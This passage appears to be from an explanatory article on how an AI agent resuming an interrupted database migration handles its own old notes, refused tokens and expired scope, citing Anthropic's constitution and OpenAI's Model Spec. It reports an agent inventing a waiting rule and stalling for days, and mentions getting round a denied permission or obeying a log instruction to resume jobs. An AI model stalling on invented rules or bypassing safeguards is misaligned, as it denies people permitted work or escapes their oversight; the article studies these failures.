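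After a request was rejected, one agent wrote in its notes that it must wait for another record before trying again. The rejection had set no such condition, but the agent was still waiting days later because it trusted its own note. When the researchers corrected a planted note that wrongly prohibited contact, agents resumed permitted inquiries and still respected genuine prohibitions.

Suppose a resuming agent decides at 04:14 to hold the migration and writes "do not continue without approval" in its notes. After the next restart, it could easily mistake this for the owner's instruction. In a better note, the agent would state that it had chosen to wait, why, whom it had asked and what would end the wait.

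### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The two companies' published norms combine parts of all three views. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately responsible for it to stop it, although Claude may object. The January 2026 version also acknowledges that waiting for people slows long tasks. It encourages Claude to find a way to ask while continuing with other useful work, and to keep its choices reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

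The same document warns Claude, when it meets an obstacle such as a denied permission, against reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply. It says that reporting an unfinished task is better than getting around the safeguard. If another agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. A resuming agent could treat an approval in its own old notes in much the same way.

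Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has required autonomous work to have an agreed scope. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects it may cause and when it must ask. It must also include a time or condition at which all activity, including that of sub-agents, ends unless the user authorizes more. If that time passed during the interruption, the agent must not continue, even if it can prove that it only crashed. The Model Spec also gives text in tool results no authority by default, so an instruction in a log to resume all jobs would not count as permission.

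### The migration agent's next step

At 04:14 the migration agent can start with a few limited checks, such as whether the task list shows a cancellation, which tables are complete, and whether anyone else has written to them since 22:31. It should not try old tokens or request a new write token, because a working token would not give it permission.

If the checks are inconclusive, the agent should write to the person who assigned the migration. It should list the last completed table, the refused token and the changed setting, and say that it doesn't know whether the interruption was deliberate. It should also name the exact step it proposes to take, so that the person can approve or forbid it with a short reply.

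If no one replies and the half-finished migration is causing errors for customers, waiting becomes more harmful. The agent can then contact whoever is on call for the database. That person can see records that the agent cannot, and may have the authority to finish the migration, undo it or leave it alone until morning.
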